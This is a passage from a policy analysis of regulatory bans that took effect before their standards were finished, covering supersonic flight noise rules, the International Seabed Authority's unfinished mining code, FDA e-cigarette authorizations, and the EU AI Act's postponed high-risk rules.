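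Critics of the ban plausibly reply that an airliner allowed to fly supersonic only over oceans has fewer routes over which to spread its development costs. The FAA now calls the ban "an unnecessary restraint on the growth of the U.S. aviation sector". Yet the only savings it could quantify were about $2.4 million in paperwork costs over five years, for industry and government combined. It could not estimate revenue, fares or the number of routes. It knew of two manufacturers actively developing supersonic passenger aircraft.

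Airport noise rules are a separate obstacle, and they fit the definition of a placeholder ban better than the overland rule does. By law, the FAA must set noise standards for an aircraft before it can certify the design. It proposed takeoff and landing standards for supersonic aircraft in 1990, then withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. It proposed new ones in 2020 but turned to negotiating an international standard instead. The agency therefore doesn't expect the overland rule alone to lead anyone to apply for certification. Since 2018 a company has been able to ask the FAA to write a noise standard just for its aircraft, but as of June 2026 none had asked.

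## Deep-sea mining: an international deadline that was missed

Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. The main target is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. Polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie scattered across it. The zone is outside every country's waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state can own it, and its minerals are the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which the convention created, controls mining there.

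A company that wants to mine under the convention needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the ISA, in the form of an approved "plan of work". Exploration and exploitation (commercial mining) need separate approvals. The ISA adopted its exploration rules between 2000 and 2012 and has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has not finished the exploitation rules, which would complete its Mining Code.

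Without those rules, the ISA has no agreed environmental limits, royalty rates or inspection procedures to write into a mining contract, so it normally can't grant one. This is close to a pure placeholder ban, but the treaty makes an exception that favors the applicant when the rules are late.

### The two-year rule

The exception is in the annex to the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* of the convention. Paragraph 15 of section 1 lets the ISA's Council, a body of 36 member states, write exploitation rules whenever it thinks they are needed or decides that commercial mining is imminent. A state may also request the rules if one of its nationals intends to apply for a mining contract, and the Council must then adopt them within two years.

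If the Council misses the deadline, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" any pending mining plan. It must base its decision on the convention, the principles in the annex and any rules it has adopted provisionally, and it may not discriminate among contractors.

Applicants can read this as an order to approve, and the word "shall" supports that reading. Opponents can point to the word "consider", since the Council would have little reason to consider an application it had to accept. The convention also requires effective protection of the marine environment, and a plan might not meet that requirement. The paragraph doesn't define provisional approval either, so it might allow a company to start mining or only hold its place until the rules are ready.

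The voting rules also help applicants. The ISA's Legal and Technical Commission, which has 41 members, reviews each plan first and decides by simple majority. If it recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, which must include a majority in each of four voting chambers. Three of the chambers have four members each, and one of these represents the largest investors in seabed mining. If all 36 Council members voted, opponents would need 24 votes, and any two members of a four-member chamber could still prevent the rejection. If the Council makes no decision within 60 days, the plan normally counts as approved.

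Adopting regulations, by contrast, takes consensus in the Council, so one determined state can delay them. Blocking the regulations is therefore easier than blocking an application the commission supports. A late Mining Code could open the seabed to mining, whereas EPA's hard hammer would have closed landfills to any waste without a standard.

### What happened after Nauru's request

In June 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru made such a request for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The two-year deadline passed on July 9, 2023, with no code in place. That month an observer was still asking whether anyone knew enough to predict the damage from mining, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 28th Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*.

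NORI had no mining application pending when the deadline passed, so the Council didn't have to settle what the disputed phrase meant. It kept negotiating and set a new target of adopting the regulations in 2025.

It missed that date too. In July 2025 the Council finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations (Bottollier-Depois, 2025, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*), but the text still had many brackets marking disputed wording (IISD, *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code*). In March 2026 the members discussed 29 of 32 outstanding issues, often without resolving them (Ocean Mining Intel, *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*).

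Accounts of the July 2026 session differ in tone. *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026), from the Pacific news service PINA, describes the rules as "no closer to completion". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's much more detailed *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* credits delegates with progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and rules against monopolies. Neither gives a date for adoption.

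Meanwhile, opposition grew. Palau, Fiji and Samoa formed an alliance for a moratorium in 2022, and by the end of the July 2026 session 46 countries, including Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom, had called for a moratorium or a "precautionary pause". Nauru's request may have contributed, because governments had had little reason to take a position while mining seemed far off.

### What the delegates could not agree on

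Part of the environmental dispute is over threshold values, which the commission is developing to limit the changes that mining may cause in the surrounding water and seabed. Ireland wanted to concentrate on toxicity, turbidity (how cloudy the water becomes), noise and light, and to add thresholds for loss of biodiversity and habitat. It acknowledged that gaps in the data make it hard to choose figures. Brazil had the same worry about some of the existing proposals. The Philippines insisted that no exploitation should begin until thresholds exist.

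Nauru, now called Naoero at the ISA, favored an "outcome-based" approach, in which the rules set a result and leave the contractor some freedom over how to reach it. The African Group of states did not want this approach to replace minimum requirements.

Delegates also disagreed about how many standards to include in "phase 1" of the work plan, the set the ISA must finish before it considers the first application. Germany wanted more because companies need to know the standards before they can prepare an application. China warned against expanding the phase indefinitely. With a longer list, miners would know more about what they have to do, but they would also have to wait longer to apply.

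The argument over royalties is partly about who pays for damage. Some delegates thought the ISA could calculate the environmental cost of mining and charge for it. Others called this premature because so little is known about the ecosystems. Several wanted predictable payment rates for contractors. Countries that mine the same metals on land also expect compensation for lost sales. Oceans North, an observer group, cited a model in which those losses reach $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the ISA would earn that year.

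The Council hasn't settled whether inspectors must avoid interfering with production when they check machinery, or whether they may enter a company's offices on land. Germany proposed that independent experts monitor at least the early phase of mining and that data go directly to the ISA, bypassing the contractor where possible. A few delegations opposed the plan and questioned what it would add.

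Liability depends on who controls a contractor. A small state sponsors NORI and a foreign company owns it, so damage claims could exceed what the sponsor can pay. The Netherlands and Canada have drafted a standard for deciding who has "effective control" of a contractor, which affects which states must sponsor it and may be liable for damage. In March 2026 the Council left open the question of liability statements from parent companies.

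The Metals Company wanted a finished code so that it could apply to mine. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, told the Council in July 2026 that the draft "remains fundamentally unfit for adoption" and asked for a moratorium. Deep-sea mining has no obvious counterpart to the waste treatment firms of the 1980s, which profited from strict standards only once EPA had finished them. Environmental groups would mostly prefer no mining, and competing mines on land benefit from every year of delay.

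### The American route

The United States never joined the convention. Its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) grant exploration licenses and commercial recovery permits for the international seabed. The law was largely dormant until March 2025, when The Metals Company's American subsidiary announced it would apply under it.

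On April 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources*, to speed up mining permits in and beyond American waters. The ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that unilateral mining would violate international law, and many member states have since taken the same position. At the July 2026 session, the United States defended its environmental standards and pointed out that it had not approved any application.

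The ISA has had trouble responding. In January 2026, following a 2025 Council decision, Carvalho asked all 21 contractors whether they had done anything that might breach their obligations. All said no, and two called the request unlawful. NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, another subsidiary of The Metals Company, then asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the international sea tribunal to suspend the inquiry. By the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account, the chamber's orders of July 18 were mixed. The chamber required the ISA to explain the procedures behind the inquiry to the companies, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute while the case continues. PINA, however, reported the result as a defeat for a contractor that had tried to block an investigation.

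Two days later the Council took up NORI's request to extend its exploration contract. Greenpeace urged members to use the debate to respond to unilateral mining. It argued that NORI had gathered data under its ISA contract that its sister company then used in the American application. The Council granted the extension, although several governments stressed that this did not prejudge the inquiry. The Assembly, which represents all ISA members, later discussed asking the tribunal for an advisory opinion on mining outside the treaty, but could not agree to.

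The American permitting process continued. A second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., said NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance" (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). In August NOAA published TMC USA's combined application for exploration and commercial recovery, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). The same month NOAA announced a study of the environmental effects of exploration (Stevenson, 2026, *NOAA to study environmental effects of deep-sea mining*).

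Two conservation groups sued on September 30, alleging that NOAA had certified the company's exploration application without releasing the studies behind it (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). NOAA appears not to have made a decision by the first days of December.

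The ISA has no authority over the exploration leases that the Trump administration awarded in November. Those leases cover American federal waters, according to *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026).

### How much leverage the deadline gave

The two-year rule let one small state set a timetable for an organization with more than 170 members. It also let The Metals Company threaten to apply under general principles if the Council didn't finish the detailed rules. Governments that wanted strict limits had to negotiate knowing the company could do this.

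The threat was weaker than the wording suggests. The deadline passed more than three years ago, and the ISA still hasn't approved a mine. A provisional approval may be worth little to a company that has to raise money for ships and processing plants, because the final rules could make the project unprofitable.

Some delegates still want deadlines of this kind. In July 2026 Council members agreed that the ISA should consider a mining plan only if it had adopted an environmental management plan for the region. One delegation then suggested that the ISA should have to consider an application after two years even without a regional plan. Observers objected that an arbitrary deadline could lead to poor plans. It would also give a company that expected to do better without a regional plan less reason to help finish one.

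The American route gives the company another kind of leverage, because it may no longer need the ISA's approval. China told the Council that agreeing on the regulations would be the best answer to unilateral mining. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition instead urged the ISA to resist pressure to hurry. Companies may be able to bypass any treaty that restricts their industry if a state capable of supporting that industry stays outside it, and the international limits some people propose for AI would have the same weakness.

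It is hard to know how much the missed deadline contributed to The Metals Company's decision to seek a permit under American law. That law had been available throughout the negotiations, and the company announced its plan to use it soon after a sympathetic administration took office. Leaving the ISA process also carries risks. The coalition wants ISA members to stop their citizens and companies from taking part in unauthorized mining, and it has suggested a blacklist. So far, though, the company has kept its ISA exploration contracts while applying for an American permit.

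### What the delay did for the science

Supporters of a pause can argue that missing the deadline was better than meeting it. The ISA's ban covers only commercial mining, so researchers could continue studying the seabed and even test equipment there. The FAA's ban on supersonic flight restricted such tests much more.

One substantial result came six weeks before the 2023 deadline, when Rabone and colleagues published *How many metazoan species live in the world's largest mineral exploration region?*, a count of the animal species recorded in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. They found records of 5,578 species and estimated that about 90% had no scientific name. A mining code finished by the deadline could have made little use of these findings.

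NORI tested a nodule collector in its contract area in 2022. *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity* (Stewart et al., 2025), which The Metals Company funded, compared samples from before and after the test. In the collector's tracks, the density of small animals living in the sediment fell by 37% and the number of species by 32%. Setting a threshold for biodiversity loss would require measurements like these, though one short trial can't show what decades of mining would do.

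The delay also discouraged some research. The head of the Legal and Technical Commission reported in July 2026 that many contractors were spending far less on exploration than they had planned, and that they blamed the missing regulations. She called some of their studies excellent, but said many contractors needed to explain better how their work would support an environmental impact assessment. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative, a network of scientists and other specialists, warned that contractors put different amounts of effort into sampling their areas, which may leave large gaps in the baseline data.

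More data will not allow mining to start unless governments agree on how much is enough. Vanuatu asked the July 2026 Assembly to identify the most important gaps and consider how to judge whether the evidence is adequate. Its delegates distinguished the "best available science", which may be poor, from "sufficient scientific evidence". The Assembly reached no consensus and will return to the question in July 2027.

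## E-cigarettes: applications that were due before the evidence rules were final

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides case by case how much evidence an e-cigarette application needs. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 prohibits the sale of a new tobacco product without the agency's authorization. A product counts as new if nobody sold it in the United States before February 15, 2007, so practically every e-cigarette is new. The FDA must deny an application unless the company shows that its product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health".

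That phrase is a legal test, so the law was not purely a placeholder ban. But a company could not tell from the act what study to run. Makers of flavored e-cigarettes learned what the test required of them mostly from the FDA's denial letters, which began to arrive about a year after their applications were due.

In *Drip More LLC v. FDA* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said the FDA must consider the population as a whole. E-cigarettes can help smokers quit cigarettes but can also attract teenagers who have never smoked. The agency has to compare the two effects using "well-controlled investigations" or other "valid scientific evidence".

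Suppose a mango e-liquid would lead 1,000 smokers a year to switch and 400 teenagers to start using nicotine. Even if the FDA knew those figures, it would have to decide how many new teenage users to accept for each smoker who switches. The act requires it to weigh the two effects against each other but sets no ratio, whereas Congress gave EPA a specific number for lead in liquid waste.

### Four years of extensions

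E-cigarettes reached the American market in 2007, and at first the FDA did not regulate them as tobacco products. Sales surged after 2010. By one estimate, about 3.6 million middle and high school students used an e-cigarette within a 30-day period in 2020. In May 2016 the FDA issued its "deeming rule", which brought e-cigarettes under the 2009 act. When the rule took effect that August, nearly every e-cigarette on sale became illegal.

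The FDA announced that it would let existing products stay on sale for two to three years while their makers applied and waited for a decision. It did this through enforcement discretion, an agency's freedom to choose which violations to pursue. In 2017 it postponed the application deadline for e-cigarettes to August 2022.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued. In 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the FDA could not put off the act's requirements in this way, and ordered companies to apply by May 2020. The judge later extended the deadline to September 9, 2020, because of the pandemic. Products whose makers applied on time could stay on sale for up to a year while the FDA reviewed them.

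All this applied only to products already on the market in August 2016. A company with a newer e-cigarette officially had to get authorization before selling it.

### The evidence the FDA wanted

Companies had only a proposed rule and the FDA's guidance while they prepared their applications, and neither was binding. In the guidance, the FDA suggested that applicants would probably not need new long-term clinical studies, according to LAW.co's text of a later appeals court ruling, *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026). The agency also recommended that applicants compare their products' health risks with those of products already on sale.

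On August 26, 2021, the FDA denied applications for about 55,000 flavored products from three companies, and it denied hundreds of thousands more within weeks. It published the final rule on what an application must contain on October 5, nearly thirteen months after applications were due.

Drip More, a company founded in 2016, makes e-liquids under the brand Candy King, in flavors such as Strawberry Bubblegum. It applied for 64 products on the last possible day, and the FDA denied them all on October 14, 2021. The FDA explained in its denial order that Drip More could have supplied a randomized controlled trial or a longitudinal cohort study comparing its flavors with a tobacco-flavored e-cigarette. The FDA would have considered other evidence if it was strong enough. Drip More had submitted a customer survey, but it did not cover the specific products, compare flavors, or track whether people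 smoked less over time. The FDA found no adequate comparison, so it did not review the rest of the applications.

This requirement became known as the comparative-efficacy standard. The FDA reasons that flavored products pose a greater risk to teenagers, who like fruit and candy flavors and have little interest in tobacco flavor. The maker of a flavored product therefore has to show that the product benefits adults more than a tobacco-flavored one would.

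In a randomized trial, researchers would randomly assign smokers to the flavored product or the tobacco-flavored one and count how many in each group gave up cigarettes. A cohort study would follow smokers who had chosen a product themselves. Either study might have to be large. If 10% of smokers give up cigarettes with the tobacco flavor and 12% with mango, a trial needs roughly 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 15% give up cigarettes with mango, about 700 in each group would be enough.

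In the final rule, the FDA refused "to create a series of criteria" that every product must meet and said it would assess each one individually.

### Six million products and 45 authorizations

The FDA has received applications for more than six million e-cigarette products and had authorized 45 by May 2026, according to figures that a federal appeals court cited in *NicQuid v. FDA* (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The companies in that case counted more than 1.2 million denials of flavored products. Much of the gap between applications and denials comes from one company, JD Nova. The FDA rejected its applications for about 4.5 million products as incomplete in August 2021.

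These totals make the odds look worse than they were for a well-prepared applicant. Each combination of flavor and nicotine strength can count as a separate product, so a small shop that mixes 20 flavors in five strengths has 100 products. Many applications were also poor. The FDA blamed low-quality applications for slowing it down, according to GAO's *Tobacco Products*, a September 2026 review by Congress's auditors.

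The GAO figures cover all tobacco products. Companies filed just over a thousand applications in 2018 and 2019 combined, then more than 25 million in the next two years. At the end of 2025, the FDA still had not finished reviewing almost 132,000 of these. The act gives the FDA 180 days to decide, but the average review from 2018 to 2025 took 507 days. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026), an article critical of the agency, reports that the FDA routinely violates the deadline. A product does not become authorized when the FDA misses the deadline, so a company that obeys the law has to keep waiting.

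Most of the authorizations went to brands that large tobacco companies own. R.J. Reynolds received the first, for a Vuse device with tobacco-flavored cartridges, two days before the FDA denied Drip More. The FDA authorized four menthol products from NJOY, an Altria subsidiary, in June 2024, and tobacco and menthol products from Juul in July 2025. The FDA said the menthol applicants had shown that their menthol products benefited smokers more than their tobacco-flavored versions did.

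In May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorized four products from Glas, including the first fruit flavors. A month later ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reported that, according to an agency memo, the fruit flavors were not significantly better than tobacco ones. Other evidence may have made up for this, or the FDA may have relaxed the comparison. The next applicant would need to know which before deciding whether to pay for a trial.

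When the FDA issued the deeming rule, it estimated that an application would cost roughly $130,000 on average for an e-liquid and $470,000 for a device. At the e-liquid figure, applications for Drip More's 64 products would cost about $8.3 million, though a company can reuse much of the work from one flavor to the next. A trial with thousands of smokers would probably push the cost well above the average.

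### The Supreme Court on changing the standard

The best-known challenge came from two e-liquid makers, including Wages and White Lion Investments. They argued that the FDA had told them one thing before the deadline and demanded another afterward. They based part of their argument on fair notice, the principle that the government must make its requirements clear before penalizing anyone for not meeting them.

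In January 2024, a majority of the full Fifth Circuit sided with the companies. The Fifth Circuit (2024) said in a later case that it had ruled this way because the FDA had not given fair notice that it required long-term studies, had not acknowledged or adequately explained its change of position, and had ignored the companies' reliance on its earlier guidance.

The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that decision on April 2, 2025, Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change, gives good reasons and takes account of people who seriously relied on the old one. But the justices found that the FDA hadn't changed its position on the evidence for these flavors in the way the companies alleged. The law firm Wiggin describes the guidance as ambiguous and full of caveats, and thinks the lower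 court was too eager to find firm promises in it.

Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the opinion, also held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest" (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025)). So companies that had built a business during the years when the FDA held off enforcement could not cite those years as a reason to stay open.

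The ruling left two issues unresolved. The FDA had told applicants that their plans for keeping products away from teenagers would matter, then denied the applications without evaluating those plans. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to decide whether this error could have affected the result, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025). The Ninth Circuit has since found the same omission harmless in Drip More's case. The justices also did not consider whether the FDA should have adopted its standard as a formal rule.

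### Making a rule by refusing applications

To make a formal rule, a US agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them. It can also develop standards by deciding individual cases, as the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* in 1947. In August 2026 two appeals courts disagreed about which of these the FDA had done.

On August 10 the Ninth Circuit held that the FDA could apply the comparative-efficacy standard to Drip More without making a rule first. Nine days later, in NicQuid's case, the Fifth Circuit held that the FDA had to make a rule first. The judges pointed out that the standard applied to anyone who might submit a flavored product, and that internal memos appeared to leave reviewers no choice about using it. The FDA had also developed the standard in advance rather than while judging a particular application. The judges concluded that the standard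 had become a ban in practice, and that the companies it bound had never had a chance to comment on it.

The ruling is in tension with one the same court issued eight weeks earlier. In *VDX Distro v. FDA*, a Fifth Circuit panel upheld the FDA's denial of menthol products and called the standard a balancing test, not a ban. But that panel was interpreting only the term "tobacco product standard" in the 2009 act, and it did not decide the broader question.

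The Fifth Circuit canceled the FDA's denial of NicQuid's application and told the agency to rethink the standard, adopt it properly, or find another lawful procedure. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA’s Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) predicted that the agency would appeal. Until the split among courts is resolved, a manufacturer's chances depend on where it can sue. NicQuid is based outside the Fifth Circuit's territory, but the court let it join a case with a Texas retailer.

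### Case-by-case judgment and its critics

The FDA has a good reason to avoid fixed criteria, because the market changes quickly. In 2020 it focused its enforcement on sweet-flavored cartridges like those Juul had sold, and teenagers moved to disposable e-cigarettes, such as Elf Bars, in the same flavors. Criteria written for cartridges would have been out of date within a year or two. Products with the same flavor can also differ in how much nicotine they deliver and how easily teenagers can buy them, so reviewing each one can in principle allow finer distinctions than a rule could.

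Defenders of the denials can add that companies always knew they needed solid science, because the act requires it. Someone has to bear the risk when evidence is missing, and Congress put that burden on the seller. The Ninth Circuit observed that Drip More had offered no evidence that its candy flavors were less risky to young people than anyone else's.

Small manufacturers reply that they did what the agency asked. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Fifth Circuit Rejects FDA's Regulatory Bait-And-Switch* (2026), a post from a group that filed a brief supporting NicQuid, accuses the FDA of yielding to political pressure and demanding information that it had earlier described as unnecessary. A company that learned in August 2021 that it needed a cohort study had missed the chance to start one in 2019. It could apply again, but it risked enforcement if it kept selling in the meantime.

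The case for individual judgment is weakest where the FDA exercised little of it. An earlier Fifth Circuit panel criticized a review form with boxes showing only whether an application included a randomized trial or a cohort study. If reviewers were going to ask the same question about every flavored product, the FDA could have announced the question before the deadline and lost little flexibility. It is unclear how many companies this would have saved, since many could not have afforded the studies, and some that could would have found no benefit from their flavors.

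Small firms have also challenged the cost of the rules. The Fifth Circuit upheld the 2021 application rule, accepting the FDA's conclusion that the rule would not significantly affect many small businesses (Tobacco Reporter's *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA’s Vape Rule*). In a case about nicotine pouches, a federal court in Florida found that the FDA had probably acted illegally by requiring expensive tests without analyzing what they would cost small companies (Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says*).

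### Selling without permission

Altria estimated in early 2025 that illegal flavored disposables made up more than 60% of the US e-cigarette market. Altria sells authorized products and wants stricter enforcement, so it has an interest in a high figure, but the FDA also describes the illicit market as widespread.

The maker of the imaginary headband earned nothing until a standard arrived, but an e-cigarette company that expects no enforcement can save the cost of an application and sell the whole time, taking sales from companies that wait for permission. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds are now challenging the FDA's application rule in court, arguing that late reviews hold back their products for years while illegal Chinese ones enter the market in large numbers (Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*).

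In 2026 the FDA adopted an enforcement policy that lets some products onto the market before they complete the review. Pediatricians, health groups and parents sued in July, as earlier plaintiffs had done over the previous extensions (Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). In October the maker of Naked 100, a flavored e-liquid, asked to join the case on the FDA's side, because a ruling against the policy could take its products off the shelves (Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*).

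On September 28 the FDA (2026) announced that it would consider replacing its application rule, citing the illicit market, the pace of new products and the need for "greater clarity and predictability". Meanwhile it will keep reviewing applications under the 2009 test, which only Congress can change.

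## The EU AI Act: high-risk rules postponed because the standards were late

The European Union also set a start date for strict rules before companies had the technical standards needed to comply. Its AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and the rules for "high-risk" AI systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The standards fell behind schedule, so legislators postponed the rules through an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before they were due to start.

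A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws can be high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, may not put a high-risk system on the EU market unless it meets the Act's essential requirements. This also applies to providers outside Europe, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

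The Act is only partly a placeholder ban. Legislators wrote the broad requirements into the law and left standards bodies to write the measurable ones. Once the rules apply, a company can sell a high-risk system before a standard exists if it can show in some other way that the system meets the law's requirements.

### What the maker of a hiring tool must show

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. Article 6 and point 4 of Annex III make this a high-risk system, because it filters applications and evaluates candidates. Articles 9 to 15 require the company to manage the tool's risks, use training and test data that represent the applicants well enough, keep records, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. Article 15 also requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the company must state the tool's level of accuracy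 in the instructions for use.

The company tests its tool on 1,000 old applications, 200 of them from people recruiters judged qualified. The tool recommends 200 applicants, of whom 150 are qualified, and misses the other 50 who are qualified. It sorts 900 of the 1,000 correctly, so the company can advertise 90% accuracy. But a tool that rejected everybody would score 80%. The overall figure can also hide differences between groups. If the qualified applicants were half men and half women, the tool might have found 85 of the 100 men and only 65 of the 100 women.

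Article 15 doesn't specify which of these figures matters or how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. The recruiters' past judgments may also have been biased, in which case the tool could score well by repeating their mistakes. A standard could specify which measures to report, how many applications to test and which groups to compare. It might set a minimum score or only require the company to choose one and justify it.

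No authority has to approve the tool before it goes on sale. Under Article 43, most Annex III providers check their own work against the requirements. They then sign a declaration that the tool complies and register the tool in an EU database. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the rules.

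Without a standard, the maker of the hiring tool could choose its own measure of accuracy and start selling. A national authority could later disagree and fine it, so the maker would be more like a company under a duty of reasonable care than an e-cigarette maker waiting for the FDA. A biometric provider would be worse off, because it can assess its own system only if it has followed harmonised standards or a substitute from the Commission. While neither exists, it has to pay an outside body to do the assessment.

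### What a harmonised standard adds

The harmonised standards that the Commission requests are voluntary. Companies that follow them get a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If the hiring tool followed a standard on accuracy, an authority that wanted to take action would have to show that the tool was not accurate enough, whereas without the standard the company would have to prove its accuracy.

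The presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. An existing international standard may not be an adequate substitute. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, helps companies set up a management system for AI, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new standard.

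That was one of ten areas in which the Commission requested standards. The others include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

### Why the standards were late

In May 2023 the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations made up of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024, so for the first year the committee was preparing standards for a law whose text could still change. The committee's deadline was April 2025.

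CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and the Commission updated its request in June 2025. Sources give different dates for the new deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, gives August 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the standards bodies, gives August 2026. Most of the standards were not ready by either date. Even August 2026 would have left companies no time to prepare, since the high-risk rules were due to start that month.

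The slides attribute the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. The newsletter adamleonsmith adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice to copy. The EPA had an easier job with hazardous waste because working treatments already existed.

Late standards are also common in the EU. According to the newsletter, the revision of a cement standard lasted more than a decade, and AI may be a little harder to standardize. Makers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments because standards for some cybersecurity duties were not ready until 2025.

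In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the main AI standards by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the public consultation, called the enquiry, had a positive result. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then save comments from the consultation for the next version. If a consumer group found a mistake, the standard might therefore be published with it, and the group would have to wait for a correction.

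The Commission was late with its own work too. The Act gave it until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. In November 2025 it listed twelve kinds of guidance it was still preparing, including these guidelines and instructions for applying the high-risk requirements. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and these carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards would. But the Act doesn't require this, and in July 2026 legislators listed common specifications among the things that were late.

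### The Commission's trigger and the dates that replaced it

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed starting the high-risk rules only once the Commission decided that companies had enough support to comply. Annex III systems would have to comply six months after that decision and Annex I systems twelve months after. If the Commission made no decision, the rules would start anyway on two backstop dates.

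| | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Adopted amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | Six months after the Commission's decision, or December 2, 2027 if earlier | December 2, 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Twelve months after the Commission's decision, or August 2, 2028 if earlier | August 2, 2028 |
| If the standards are late | Rules start anyway | Rules wait until the backstop date | Rules start anyway |

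The Commission would have had some discretion over what counted as enough support, which could include standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. Companies therefore couldn't have predicted the start date just by following JTC 21's progress. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called the result "a moving target" for businesses. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, complained that a clear deadline had become "clunky and uncertain" for developers, their customers and regulators.

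By early February 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, and Parliament's lead committees had both written drafts that replaced the trigger with fixed dates. A Parliament spokesperson said the legislators hoped this would make the rules clearer and more predictable (Pinsent Masons, *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*). Parliament voted for the amendment on June 16 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

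The adopted text dropped the conditional trigger, and Article 113 now gives only the two dates. The preamble says the Commission should have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but if the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them unless legislators pass another amendment.

The trigger would have given companies with employees on JTC 21 a reason to draw out the drafting, because delay could have postponed their own obligations until as late as the backstop date. With fixed dates, a company that wants the presumption of conformity needs the committee to finish. But legislators have already postponed the rules once because the standards were late, and companies may reasonably expect them to do it again.

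### Who writes the standards

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. The slides that the Council of the European Union circulated describe participants from more than 20 countries, including large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and other nongovernmental organizations. The slides don't give the number from each group, so they don't show how much of the drafting is done by employees of companies that will have to follow the standards.

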